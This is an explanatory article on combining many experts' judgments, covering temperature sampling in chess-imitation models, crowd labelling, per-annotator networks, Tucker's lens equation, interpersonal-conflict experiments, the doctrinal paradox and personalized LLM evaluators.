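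| Panel, tested on harder questions | Equal weights | Performance weights | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three strong models | 86.0% | 88.0% | 87.8% |
| Seven models of mixed quality | 83.8% | 87.8% | 88.0% |

Adding four mostly weaker models reduced the accuracy of the equal average by 2.2 points but hardly affected the weighted one. In both panels, the weighted average performed about as well as the best model alone, but it made fewer confident mistakes. In the mixed panel, it gave a wrong answer with more than 70% confidence on 1.8% of questions, compared with 3.3% for the best model.

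## Can an AI trained on many experts outperform all of them?

An AI that only imitates a group of experts can outperform each of them if the experts make different mistakes and the AI gives its most likely answer instead of a random draw from what it has learned.

A regression removes a judge's inconsistency by predicting the average response. The invented clinician rated two patients with the same cues 10 and 8, and the regression would predict 9 for both. A generative model, such as a language model, instead learns how often each response occurs. After training on many ratings like these, it would answer 10 half the time and 8 the other half, copying the clinician's inconsistency along with the rule. It would therefore be only as accurate as the clinician, and less accurate than the regression.

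Averaging many of the generative model's answers would bring back the 9. But nobody can average chess moves or disease names, so for answers like these the system has to favour the most likely response. Developers control how strongly it does so with a setting called temperature, τ. A response with probability p gets a new probability proportional to p^(1/τ). Suppose three responses have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. At a temperature of 1, the system gives them in those proportions. At 0.5, the first response rises to 66%, and at 0.1 to 99%.

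### Drawing from the pool or voting

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out what temperature does to a system trained on several experts. They assumed that each of k experts is equally likely to answer any given question and that the system has unlimited data. The system then learns the average of the experts' response distributions:

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ f_i(y|x)

Here f_i(y|x) is the probability that expert i gives answer y to question x. Drawing an answer from this mixture is the same as picking an expert at random and copying their answer. The system's expected score is therefore the average of the experts' scores, which cannot exceed the best expert's score.

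Sampling at a low temperature can let a model outperform every expert it was trained on. Suppose one chess player finds the best move in a position 40% of the time and otherwise makes blunder A, while another finds it 40% of the time and otherwise makes blunder B. At a temperature of 1, a model that imitates both equally plays the best move 40% of the time, as often as either player, and each blunder 30% of the time. Near zero, it plays the best move almost every time, because that is its most likely move.

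Zhang and colleagues describe this as a majority vote among the experts. In an ordinary vote, though, each player would name their usual move, and the best move would get no votes. The system does better here because it counts all the moves the players make, including good ones that are neither player's usual choice.

An AI can also outperform a single expert it learned from, as long as the expert's errors are spread across different wrong answers. Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) found something similar in *Who Said What*, where they trained a small neural network on images of handwritten digits whose labels they had deliberately corrupted. With 80% of the labels wrong, the network misread only 8.2% of new digits, compared with 1.0% after training on correct labels. The right label was still the most common one for each digit, at 20%, because the errors were spread over nine wrong labels,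 each with about 9%. Learning was far less efficient, however, as 60,000 of these labels were only about as useful as 1,000 correct ones.

Like judgmental bootstrapping, sampling at low temperature removes an expert's inconsistency but does not change the expert's rule. If the expert's most frequent answer to some kind of question is wrong, the system will give that wrong answer every time.

A group may also contain knowledge that most of its members lack. Zhang and colleagues consider experts who each play perfectly in one kind of position and at random in all others. With ten experts and 20 legal moves, the nine who are guessing contribute 4.5% to every move's average probability, and the one who knows the position adds 10% to the best move. At low temperature, a system trained on all ten would pick the most probable move and so play perfectly everywhere, provided the nine guess evenly.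 If each of them chose the same tempting wrong move 20% of the time, that move would get 18%, which is more than the best move would get.

### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory on games from the chess website Lichess. They trained separate networks on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The networks learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without being given a board, the rules or anyone's rating. The researchers rated each network by having it play 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish.

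At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. A player with a 500-point rating lead normally scores about 95% of the game points. At a temperature of 1, the networks did not outperform the players they were trained on, as the theory predicts. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them even at low temperature.

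Much of the improvement came from a small number of positions. In 100 games played by the network trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The network also chose Stockfish's preferred move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. Weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious blunder, and if different players blunder in different ways, a vote among them removes most of the blunders.

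Zhang and colleagues think the third network failed because its training data was less diverse. In common positions, the players rated up to 1500 spread their choices over fewer moves than the lower-rated groups did. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that random mistakes don't fully explain the difference between a 1500-rated player and a 2000-rated one. In judgment analysis terms, the weaker players' errors come more from inconsistency and the stronger players' more from following a wrong rule, which voting cannot fix if they all share it.

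This is plausible, but three networks are little evidence, and the researchers could measure diversity only in positions that occurred more than 100 times, which excludes most of the middle of the game. A small simulation supports the general idea. Five artificial experts each used a randomly distorted version of the correct rule to sort items into ten classes. A model trained on their labels beat the best of them when the distortions were large and the temperature was low.

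The chess experiment can't separate the benefit of pooling players from the benefit of removing each player's own slips, because nobody trained a network on one player alone. *CHSM8* (2026) comes closer, with a general chess model and 14 versions of it, each trained further on a different player. Ten of those players were current top players. The versions predicted their own players' moves at most 3.2 percentage points more often than the general model did, and all stayed within 40 rating points of its strength. Most of what each version had learned about chess therefore still came from the pool.

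Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors does not show that a model can devise solutions beyond any human expert. Their theory covers only imitation. A system that also learns from winning and losing has another way to outperform the experts it imitates.

### Denoising, selection and generalization

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways an imitator can outperform its sources, each requiring different properties in the training data.

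| Route | How the system gets ahead | What the training data needs |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising | It outvotes the experts' errors | Errors that differ from expert to expert |
| Selection | It follows whoever knows the subject | Experts who write more about what they know |
| Generalization | It combines facts that no single expert holds | Varied examples of facts being combined |

To test these, Abreu and colleagues built a network of facts about invented people, places and things, so that no language model could have been trained on them before. They gave each simulated expert some correct facts and false versions of others, such as the wrong country for a person. They then trained language models on short texts by these experts.

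In the denoising test, each expert was right about only 20% of the facts. After training on 100 such experts, GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. When it sampled answers at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts.

Counting the votes makes the result less surprising. Suppose a question has 100 possible answers, and about 20 of the 100 experts give the right one. If the other 80 scatter over the 99 wrong answers, a typical wrong answer gets one vote or none, so the right answer wins. But if half of those 80 share a misconception, their wrong answer wins with 40 votes, and adding more experts of the same kind will not change that. Abreu and colleagues drew every expert's errors independently, whereas real experts read the same textbooks and see the same cues. Shared errors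 also limited the average of Goldberg's 29 clinicians, so a panel of real doctors is unlikely to produce anything like a jump from 20% to 80%.

Selection can work even when most people are wrong in the same way, because it depends on who answers which questions. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's, so each scores 60% on an even mix of questions. If each writes 80% of the answers in their own field, a system that draws from their pooled answers will be right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% of the time, which beats them both without lowering the temperature. The proof that drawing from the pool never beats the best expert doesn't apply, because it relies on each expert being equally likely to answer every question.

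Abreu and colleagues derive a condition that two experts, a and b, must meet for this to happen:

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

For each question, r is how well an expert answers it and g is the share of the answers that come from that expert. The average over all questions has to be positive, so the experts who answer a question better must generally supply more of its answers. In the simulation, experts who knew only 1% or 10% of the facts could together produce a nearly perfect model, if there were enough of them and they wrote mostly about what they knew. Goldberg's data doesn't allow for this gain, because every clinician rated every patient.

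Generalization is harder. One expert might know who directed a film and another where that director was born, while neither could say where the film's director was born. A model with a billion parameters answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule, after training that included 80,000 examples in which one expert knew both facts. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of these examples. Varying the wording of the single facts raised accuracy to 37%. Letting the model write down the intermediate fact first raised it to over 60%, because this splits the question into two that individual experts could answer.

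### Votes among real annotators

Results from real crowds are more modest. In *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026) compiled six datasets in which many people had labelled the same items and the correct labels were known.

| Task | People | Labels per item | Majority vote | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals that look alike | 20 | 5.0 | 80.8% | 65.6% |
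| Music genres | 44 | 4.2 | 69.7% | 73.3% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 164 | 10.0 | 89.3% | 83.6% |
| Positive or negative film reviews | 203 | 5.6 | 88.5% | 77.1% |
| Small photographs, many labels each | 2,571 | 51.4 | 99.2% | 94.9% |
| Small photographs, few labels each | 747 | 3.0 | 91.2% | 82.1% |

The vote was more accurate than the average person in five of the six datasets, but that is much easier than beating everyone. In the sentence task, the vote was less than half a standard deviation above the average person, so quite a few people probably did better than the vote. Some of them may just have been lucky, since many people labelled only a few items.

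### Modelling each expert separately

A majority vote also discards who gave which answer, which can be harmful when experts pursue different goals. *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (2026) proves that a system that imitates all such experts as if they were one person can fail to find a good trade-off between their goals, even with unlimited data. Training a separate system on each expert avoids this failure but requires a lot of data from each one.

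A common compromise is one network that learns from all the experts but has a separate output for each. Guan and colleagues used this design to grade photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness. One or more of 54 ophthalmologists or senior trainees graded each of the 126,522 training images on a five-step scale. Two doctors agreed about an image only 55% of the time, and a doctor who saw the same image again gave it the same grade only 71% of the time. The network had 31 outputs, one for each of the 30 doctors who had graded at least 1,000 images and one for the rest combined.

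Three retina specialists graded the 3,547 test images and discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. Each network's error rate is the percentage of images on which its grade differed from the consensus.

| What the network learned | Error rate |
|---|---|
| The doctors' average opinion | 23.83% |
| Labels adjusted for each doctor's estimated reliability | 23.74% |
| Each doctor separately, then an equal average | 21.86% |
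| Each doctor separately, then a weighted average | 20.58% |
| Each doctor separately, with weights that vary by image | 20.63% |

Averaging Goldberg's clinicians before or after modelling them made no difference, but these networks were not linear and the doctors graded different images. If a strict doctor grades one image and a lenient doctor grades a similar one, the average opinion on each makes the two eyes look different. A network with separate outputs for each doctor can learn how the doctors differ and estimate what all of them would have said about both images. Guan and colleagues also suggest that having to predict each doctor's answer makes the network learn more from every image.

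They learned the weights without using the correct diagnoses. For each training image, they combined the modelled opinions of the doctors who had not graded it, and adjusted the weights to match the opinions of those who had. A doctor's modelled opinion therefore gets more weight if it helps predict colleagues' grades, which improves accuracy only if the colleagues are usually right. They also compared the networks only with each other, so the results don't show whether the best network outperformed every doctor.

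Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, tried several versions of this idea on 27,665 social media posts. Eighteen annotators had marked posts as hate speech or not, with at least three annotators for almost every post. The researchers scored each approach by F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the hateful posts and raises few false alarms. A network trained on the majority label scored 57.3. A network with a separate output for each annotator scored 59.5 when the researchers took a majority vote of its outputs. Eighteen separate networks, one per annotator, scored only 53.5, probably because some annotators had labelled too few posts to train a network well.

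The advantage was less clear for six emotions in Reddit comments. Separate outputs did better than majority labels on two of the six, or on four after the researchers removed annotators with few labels. Most of the differences were small compared with the variation between training runs. In both datasets, the researchers scored models against the annotators' own majority vote, so a higher score means closer agreement with that vote and cannot show that a model outperformed the group.

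Separate outputs had a more consistent advantage in showing where people would disagree. On the hate speech data, the spread of predicted labels tracked the real disagreement among annotators better than the usual measures of a network's confidence. A content moderator could use that spread to decide which posts a person should review.

Training entirely separate models on each expert can work if each expert has labelled enough. In *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (Campi, Tondo and colleagues, 2026), two experts marked living organoids, tiny clumps of tissue grown from patients' tumours, in the same 80 images. One expert marked about 60 per image and the other about 40. The researchers trained ten models on each expert's marks and averaged all 20. For comparison, they averaged 20 models trained on a random mix of both experts' marks.

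The two sets of models were about equally accurate on 20 new images that the experts had marked together. But the models that were each trained on a single expert gave more realistic confidence levels. The average gap between their confidence and precision was 0.08, compared with 0.15 for the other set. When only one expert would have marked an object, only that expert's models tend to detect it, which lowers the average confidence. The result needs repeating because it comes from only two experts and 20 test images.

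The larger comparison by Wullschleger and colleagues suggests that accuracy and realistic confidence are hard to improve together. They trained classifiers on their six datasets using several methods that account for who gave each label. Some scored higher on F1 than training on majority labels, but none significantly improved both F1 and calibration. The method with the best F1 scores was poorly calibrated.

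A network that imitates several experts may also have learned more than its output for a weaker expert shows. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied Maia-2, a chess model that predicts human players' moves at a skill level the user sets. The study used positions in which the model blundered at the lowest setting and found the best move at higher ones. Simple classifiers could read 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the model's internal states with about 96% accuracy at every setting.

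Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the model's last layer, which turns those internal states into moves. In the lowest group of settings, this raised the share of best moves from 14% to 83%. Maia-2 therefore still represented these concepts while imitating weak players. The retraining recovered strong play but didn't go beyond it, since the target moves were ones Maia-2 already found at its highest setting.

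### Weights that change from case to case

Weighting experts by their reliability can go badly wrong when that reliability is estimated only from how much they agree. *When Does Consensus Beat Voting?* (He, 2026) tested STAPLE, a standard medical imaging method that jointly estimates the true outline of an organ or tumour and the reliability of each person who drew it. The images and raters were simulated, so the true outline was known. When the target filled 5% of the image, STAPLE's outline scored 0.28 for overlap with the truth, where 1 is perfect, while a majority vote scored 0.84. The paper recommends majority voting for panels of up to ten people.

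In the same simulations, a neural network that learned a separate description of each rater reached an overlap of 0.999 and gave the outlier rater the least weight. Unlike STAPLE, it could also use the image. But simulated raters may be much easier to tell apart than real ones.

Fixed weights treat an expert as equally reliable in every case, although one doctor may be better with mild cases and another with severe ones. Guan and colleagues therefore let the weights depend on the image, but the error rate was 20.63%, practically the same as 20.58% with fixed weights. They expected image-dependent weights to help more when doctors differ more in ability and working conditions.

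In *Reliable Fusion of Conflicting Experts*, Tenali, Sidheekh and colleagues (2026) tried weighting three AI experts differently for each question. All three were the same language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, instructed to act as a specialist in medicine, physics or computer science. They answered multiple-choice questions from those fields, and a second model learned from the text of each question how much weight to give each specialist.

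| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best single specialist | 62.1% |
| Fixed weights | 66.5% |
| Weights that vary by question | 66.5% |
| Always using the specialist in the question's field | 67.2% |

Both combinations were more accurate than any single specialist, although results varied by several points between trials. Weighting the specialists by question was no more accurate than using fixed weights. Knowing a question's field could add little, since even always choosing the matching specialist improved accuracy by less than a point. Specialists built from the same underlying model probably don't differ enough for it to matter much which one is used. A related method, which used the question to combine the specialists' answers without averaging them, gave the most realistic confidence levels but was less accurate, at 64.8%.

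A language model can also weigh conflicting opinions without explicit weights. In *AcuityBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 saw several physicians' conflicting ratings of how urgently a patient needed care and gave its own. One rating was clearly the most common in 165 of the cases, but GPT-5.4 chose a different one in 77 of them, so it was evidently not just counting votes. It is harder to tell whether it improved on the physicians' ratings, because the physicians themselves disagreed on these cases.

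## When experts disagree, do their rules differ or only their execution?

Two experts can disagree because they follow different rules or because they apply the same rule inconsistently, and the amount of disagreement doesn't show which. Pooling their judgments mostly removes noise if they share a rule, but creates a new rule if they don't.

Tucker's equation can separate the two causes if a second judge's judgments take the place of the criterion. Dhami and Olsson (2008), in *Evolution of the interpersonal conflict paradigm*, give this version:

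r_A = G R₁ R₂ + C √(1 − R₁²) √(1 − R₂²)

Here r_A is agreement, the correlation between the two judges' judgments of the same cases. R₁ and R₂ are the two judges' cognitive control. G is now the correlation between the predictions of the judges' linear models, so it measures how similar their rules are, whether or not the rules are good. C is the correlation between the parts of their judgments that the models don't explain.

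Suppose two judges have the same linear rule, each has an R_s of 0.80, and C is zero. Their agreement is 1 × 0.80 × 0.80, or only 0.64. Other pairs can reach the same figure for different reasons:

| Pair of judges | G | R_s of each judge | Agreement | Each judge's agreement with their own repeated ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rule, inconsistent | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Somewhat different rules, fairly consistent | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
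| Different rules, perfectly consistent | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

The last column assumes that whatever the linear models leave unexplained is random. Under that assumption, the two judges who share a rule disagree with each other exactly as much as each would disagree with their own earlier judgments if they saw the same cases again. An AI system that had learned their rule perfectly would correlate 0.80 with either judge, which is more than the judges correlate with each other, and further training could not raise that correlation on new cases.

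C is harder to interpret. If the two judges who share the rule also noticed the same unrecorded cue, C might be 0.5, which would raise their agreement to 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.82. If one took that cue as a good sign and the other as a bad one, C would be negative, and their rules would differ even though G is 1.

Hammond and a colleague, Janet Grassia, used the term "false disagreement" for people who share a rule but reach different judgments, and "false agreement" for people who reach similar judgments by different rules. Dhami and Mumpower attribute false agreement to highly correlated cues. The two experts who ranked three cues in opposite orders of importance, for example, still made predictions that correlated 0.78 when the cues correlated 0.4. Dhami and Olsson attribute both false agreement and false disagreement to poor control. That explains false agreement less well, because random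 inconsistency produces matching judgments only by luck and lowers the correlation between judgments over many cases.

Goldberg's published averages allow a rough calculation for real experts. Two of the 29 clinicians typically agreed at about 0.63, and the average R_s was 0.77. Averaging the clinicians keeps what they share and removes what they don't, so the R_s of the composite judge shows how much of their agreement was linear. Working back from it gives a G of about 0.85 and a C of about 0.30 for a typical pair:

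0.85 × 0.77 × 0.77 + 0.30 × 0.64 × 0.64 = 0.63

The clinicians' agreement would have risen to only 0.72 if they had all used the same linear rule but still departed from it at times, and to 0.85 if each had followed their own linear rule exactly. More of the disagreement therefore came from these departures than from differences in weights. Some of the departures may have been consistent nonlinear habits peculiar to one clinician, which this calculation can't distinguish from carelessness.

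### Hammond's and Brehmer's experiments on conflict

Hammond proposed in 1965 that people who want the same thing can still come into conflict because they think differently about how to achieve it. Dhami and Mumpower list four ways this can happen. People may weight the cues differently, disagree about how a cue relates to the outcome (for instance, whether more is always better), combine the cues differently, or apply their rules inconsistently.

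Hammond designed a two-stage experiment to study such conflicts. In the first stage, two participants practise separately on cases that teach each of them to rely on a different cue. In the second, they work together on new cases without knowing that they have learned different rules. Wharton (1966), in *Compromise, Learning and Cognitive Change as a Function of Induced Cognitive Conflict*, describes a version by Todd, Hammond and Wilkins in which participants rated how democratic a nation's institutions were. The two cues were how free the nation's elections were and how much control the state had over individuals.

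In the second stage, both partners judge each case, then share their judgments. If they disagree, they discuss the case until they settle on a joint answer. Each then privately writes down a revised judgment before they see the correct answer, if there is one. The first judgments show how much the partners disagree, and the private ones show whether someone who accepted the joint answer changed their mind.

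The Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer ran a long series of these experiments and reviewed the results in 1976. As partners worked together, their rules became more similar, but they also became less consistent in applying them, so they kept disagreeing almost as much as before. Brehmer attributed this to people giving up an old rule faster than they learn to apply a new one. According to Dhami and Mumpower, inconsistency caused more of the conflict than differences between the rules did.

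Invented figures show how the two changes can cancel out. If two partners start with a G of 0.50 and each has an R_s of 0.95, their agreement is 0.45. If G then rises to 0.90 while each R_s falls to 0.71, their agreement is still 0.45, so it would seem to them that neither G nor R_s had changed.

Misreading the cause of a dispute can make it worse. Dhami and Olsson warn that differences in thinking can turn into conflicts over motives and values, which make the original differences very hard to detect. Hammond and Brehmer developed a computer program, POLICY, that showed people their own and each other's rules and let them see the effects of changing those rules. This kind of feedback helped people reduce conflict faster.

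The task affected disagreement too. When the cues predicted the outcome poorly, partners agreed less because they applied their rules less consistently, not because their rules differed more. When the cues were correlated, partners agreed more even though they had done less to reconcile their rules, probably because they could be accurate without changing their rules much. When partners weren't told the right answers, they tended to compromise, which reduced conflict with no visible loss of accuracy.

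These findings apply best to people who are still learning a task together, such as annotators working with new guidelines. The participants had just learned their rules, and seeing the correct answers gave them reasons to keep changing those rules. Experienced doctors grading scans separately have less reason to revise their rules from case to case. Brehmer reported that many of the laboratory results also appeared in real tasks, which partly answers the concern that conflicts created by training might not resemble natural ones.

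A joint answer is weak evidence that two people share a rule. In Wharton's experiment, 60 students each worked with a partner who was secretly following a script. In 12 of 20 cases, the partner disagreed by two, three or four points on a nine-point scale, regardless of the cues. Both the size of the disagreement and whether the partner repeated it affected how much the pair compromised. Labels that experts agree on after a discussion may therefore depend partly on who was more insistent.

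### Comparing disagreement with self-disagreement

The most direct test is to have experts judge some cases twice. If two judges share a rule and differ only through random inconsistency, they should agree with each other as well as they agree with themselves. For ratings, an analyst can estimate how well they would agree without the inconsistency:

agreement without inconsistency = r₁₂ / √(r₁₁ × r₂₂)

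Here r₁₂ is the correlation between the judges, and r₁₁ and r₂₂ are their correlations with their own repeated ratings. If the judges correlate 0.64 with each other and with themselves, the result is 1, so there is no sign of different rules. If they correlate 0.50 with each other but 0.64 and 0.81 with themselves, the result is 0.69, and their rules probably differ. Unlike G, this measure includes nonlinear rules and unrecorded cues, as long as the judges use them the same way both times.

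In Guan and colleagues' study, ophthalmologists who graded the same eye image twice gave it the same grade 71% of the time, while two different doctors agreed only 55% of the time. If all the doctors had used the same rule with the same amount of random variation, two doctors would also have agreed about 71% of the time. So of the 45 percentage points of disagreement between doctors, about 29 would have occurred even with a shared rule, and the other 16 suggest real differences between doctors. If some doctors remembered their first grade, that would have raised the 71% figure and made the difference in rules look larger than it was.

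It takes many repeated cases to estimate one person's consistency precisely. Dhami and Ayton's bail study repeated seven cases for each of its 81 court judges. If one judge's first and second ratings of seven cases correlated 0.64, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.2 to 0.9. Seven repeats per judge can still give a useful estimate of the group's average consistency.

Asking people whether they agree is an unreliable way to find out. In an experiment that Bass, Baumgart and Shepley summarise in a newsletter of the Brunswik Society, 32 people judged how likely aircraft were to come too close to each other and predicted an automated system's judgments. They greatly overestimated how similar the system's judgments were to their own. Their predictions correlated 0.90 with their own judgments, but the system's actual judgments correlated only 0.56 with theirs.

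### Comparing the fitted rules

An analyst can also fit an equation to each judge and compare the equations, but a G below 1 doesn't prove that the rules differ, because chance distorts the weights in both equations. Suppose two judges share a rule based on 11 cues, and each has an R_s of 0.80. If the analyst fits the equations to 33 cases, the estimated G will typically be only about 0.84. With 861 cases, it will typically be about 0.99.

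A fairer test uses each equation to predict the judgments of both judges on new cases. If the second judge's equation predicts the first judge's ratings as well as the first judge's own equation does, there is no evidence that they use different rules. The new cases should include some in which the cues conflict, since otherwise even very different weights will give similar predictions.

Fitted rules showed a real difference in Adderley and Thompson's study of 36 community nurses, also in the Brunswik Society newsletter. The nurses diagnosed and chose treatment for 110 leg ulcer cases based on real patients. Accuracy here means agreement with the consensus of four specialist nurses. For diagnosis, the nurses scored 0.48, while the best equation based on the cues scored 0.63. For treatment, the nurses scored only 0.49, although the panel's decisions were much easier to predict, at 0.88.

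If C is zero, dividing agreement by predictability gives the product of G and the nurses' R_s, which is 0.76 for diagnosis and 0.56 for treatment. The lower figure for treatment could reflect different rules or less consistent execution. But the nurses also gave less weight than the panel to the most important treatment cues and more weight to less important ones. Random inconsistency could make an important cue look weaker, but it would not systematically make less important ones look stronger. At least part of the disagreement was therefore about how to choose a treatment.

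### Strictness and ranking

Two judges can rank every case identically and still disagree about many decisions because one is stricter. Suppose a second clinician in the invented eight-patient example rates every patient one point lower than the first does. Their ratings correlate perfectly, but if a rating of 6 or more means psychosis, the first clinician diagnoses it in five patients and the second in only three.

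This is why correlations and percentage agreement can give opposite impressions of the same two experts. Goldberg avoided the problem by having all the clinicians spread their ratings over the scale in the same way. When judges haven't done this, an analyst can subtract each judge's average from that judge's ratings before comparing them, provided the judges rated the same cases or cases assigned at random. Otherwise, a doctor who sees sicker patients will look harsher than one who doesn't.

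Removing differences in strictness also discards information that may matter. A doctor who refers patients at the slightest sign of disease may read scans exactly as a colleague does but worry more about missing a case. The two doctors would then rank the scans identically but differ in policy, and possibly in values.

### Grouping judges by policy

With dozens of experts, looking for groups who share a rule is more useful than comparing every pair. In the 1960s, the psychologists James Naylor and Robert Wherry did this with judgment analysis (JAN). The technique starts with a separate equation for each judge and measures how much of the variance in all the ratings these equations explain together. It then merges the two judges whose ratings a single equation can predict with the least loss of explained variance, and keeps merging until one equation covers everyone. A sharp drop in the variance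 explained means that the last merger combined people with different rules.

For example, suppose two clinicians weight the schizophrenia and paranoia scales 4 and 2, a third weights them 2 and 4, and each clinician's own equation explains 80% of the variance in their ratings. A single equation for the two who share a rule still explains 80%. Using one equation for all three lowers this to 73%, so an analyst would probably stop at two groups.

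Akhuly, in the same newsletter, used a similar method, cluster analysis, on 35 human-resources professionals. Each rated 16 hypothetical job candidates, who were either high or low on four qualities such as business orientation. They agreed poorly overall, and the analysis sorted them into four groups with different patterns of judgment. But cluster analysis can find groups even in random variation, and 16 ratings per person could contain a lot of it. Separate equations for the four groups differed, but this is weak confirmation because the groups were formed from the same ratings. A more convincing test would have been to check whether each person fell into the same group when rating new candidates.

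### Pooling experts whose rules differ

If experts use different linear rules, averaging their judgments still gives a coherent rule. Of the two clinicians, one used weights of 4 and 2 and the other used 2 and 4, which averaged to 3 and 3. Suppose two experts use those weights to score three options that differ on two qualities.

| Option | Scores on the two qualities | First expert | Second expert | Average |
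|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 and 0 | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| Y | 6 and 6 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Z | 0 and 10 | 20 | 40 | 30 |

Y has the highest average score, although neither expert would have chosen it, because both rate it a close second. If both experts score one option higher than another, its average score is also higher.

Averaging the experts' weights works less well when they also read the cues differently. Suppose one doctor rates the severity of a symptom 8 and gives it a weight of 3, while another rates it 2 and gives it a weight of 1. Their judgments are 24 and 2, which average 13. But multiplying their average severity rating by their average weight gives 5 × 2, or 10. A developer who averages the ratings and weights separately will get a different answer from one who averages the final judgments.

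Averaging can also fail when each expert's plan works only as a whole. If two doctors each prescribe a full dose of a different drug, half a dose of both may be worse than a full dose of either.

### When majority votes contradict each other

Majority votes on linked yes-or-no questions may not give a coherent rule. Suppose three judges are deciding whether a defendant owes damages for breaking a contract. They agree that, by law, the defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

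| | Was the contract valid? | Did the defendant break it? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First court judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second court judge | Yes | No | No |
| Third court judge | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of a court's judges may think a contract was valid, and a majority may think the defendant broke it, while a majority also finds the defendant not liable. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. Each judge's answers are consistent, so carelessness doesn't cause the contradiction, and asking the judges again wouldn't remove it. An AI system trained on the majority's answer to each question would learn to accept both conditions for liability and still reject liability.

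The court can avoid the contradiction by voting on the two conditions and deriving the verdict from the results, which makes the defendant liable. Or it can vote only on the verdict, which makes the defendant not liable but leaves no majority behind any reason for that verdict.

Neither method is always more accurate. Suppose each court judge has a 70% chance of being right about each condition, and all these judgments are independent. If the defendant is liable, voting on the conditions gives the right verdict 61% of the time, compared with 49% for voting on the verdict. If the contract was valid but the defendant kept to it, voting on the conditions gives the right verdict 83% of the time, compared with 89% for voting on the verdict.

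In 2002, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no voting procedure can guarantee consistent answers to linked questions like these if it accepts any consistent set of individual opinions, treats all voters equally, and settles every question in the same way using only the votes on that question. The proof doesn't apply to deriving the verdict from the conditions, because that method ignores the votes on the verdict. It also doesn't apply to copying all of one expert's answers, because that method doesn't treat the voters equally. The copied answers will be consistent if the expert's are.

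## Should an AI evaluator be fitted to one expert's scores or to a pool?

An AI evaluator usually matches an expert more closely when fitted to that expert's own scores than when fitted to the same number of colleagues' scores. But a pool provides far more scores than one expert does, so when the expert has supplied only a few, combining them with the pool's scores gives the closest match.

### Scoring business ideas

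The most direct comparison is the study of business ideas by Hirota and colleagues. Language models generated 307 product ideas from 116 patents. Twelve experts in language technology, 11 in computer science and four in materials chemistry then gave 3,109 scores on six criteria. Technical experts scored whether the patented technology could support the product, how innovative the idea was and what competitive advantage it offered. Business experts scored the need for the product and the size of its market. Both groups scored how specific the idea was. The scale for innovativeness had five levels, and the scales for the other criteria had four.

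The experts often disagreed. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative for less agreement than chance.

| Criterion | Language technology | Computer science | Materials chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.06 | −0.11 | 0.04 |
| Technical validity | −0.03 | −0.40 | −0.28 |
| Innovativeness | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
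| Competitive advantage | −0.08 | 0.24 | −0.02 |
| Need validity | −0.23 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Market size | 0.48 | −0.31 | 0.08 |

Innovativeness was the only quality on which the experts in all three fields agreed clearly better than chance. Alpha also counts differences in strictness as disagreement. If one expert scores four ideas 2, 3, 3 and 4 and another scores them 1, 2, 2 and 3, their scores correlate perfectly, but alpha (in the version for evenly spaced scores) is only 0.42.

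Hirota and colleagues tested three kinds of evaluator. The zero-shot evaluator received only the scoring instructions. The personalized evaluator also received up to nine ideas with the target expert's scores, and the aggregate evaluator received the same number with other experts' scores. The examples never came from the same patent as the idea being scored.

With four Qwen3 models of different sizes, the personalized evaluator agreed most closely with the target expert on most criteria, and its lead was larger with the bigger models. The aggregate evaluator usually came second.

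The researchers also compared which ideas the evaluators and the experts favoured. The Jaccard score divides the number of ideas that both placed above their own median by the number that at least one of them did. Top-half overlap is the share of the expert's top half that the evaluator also placed in its top half. The researchers calculated both measures for evaluators with nine examples. The last two columns give alpha for a different model, GPT-5 mini.

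| Criterion | Jaccard, aggregate | Jaccard, personalized | Overlap, aggregate | Overlap, personalized | GPT-5 mini, aggregate | GPT-5 mini, personalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.747 | 0.780 | 0.594 | 0.638 | −0.083 | 0.084 |
| Technical validity | 0.594 | 0.714 | 0.455 | 0.621 | −0.042 | −0.012 |
| Innovativeness | 0.759 | 0.715 | 0.681 | 0.560 | 0.235 | 0.233 |
| Competitive advantage | 0.718 | 0.725 | 0.660 | 0.638 | −0.028 | −0.119 |
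| Need validity | 0.483 | 0.574 | 0.611 | 0.619 | 0.189 | 0.404 |
| Market size | 0.567 | 0.648 | 0.486 | 0.667 | 0.048 | 0.257 |

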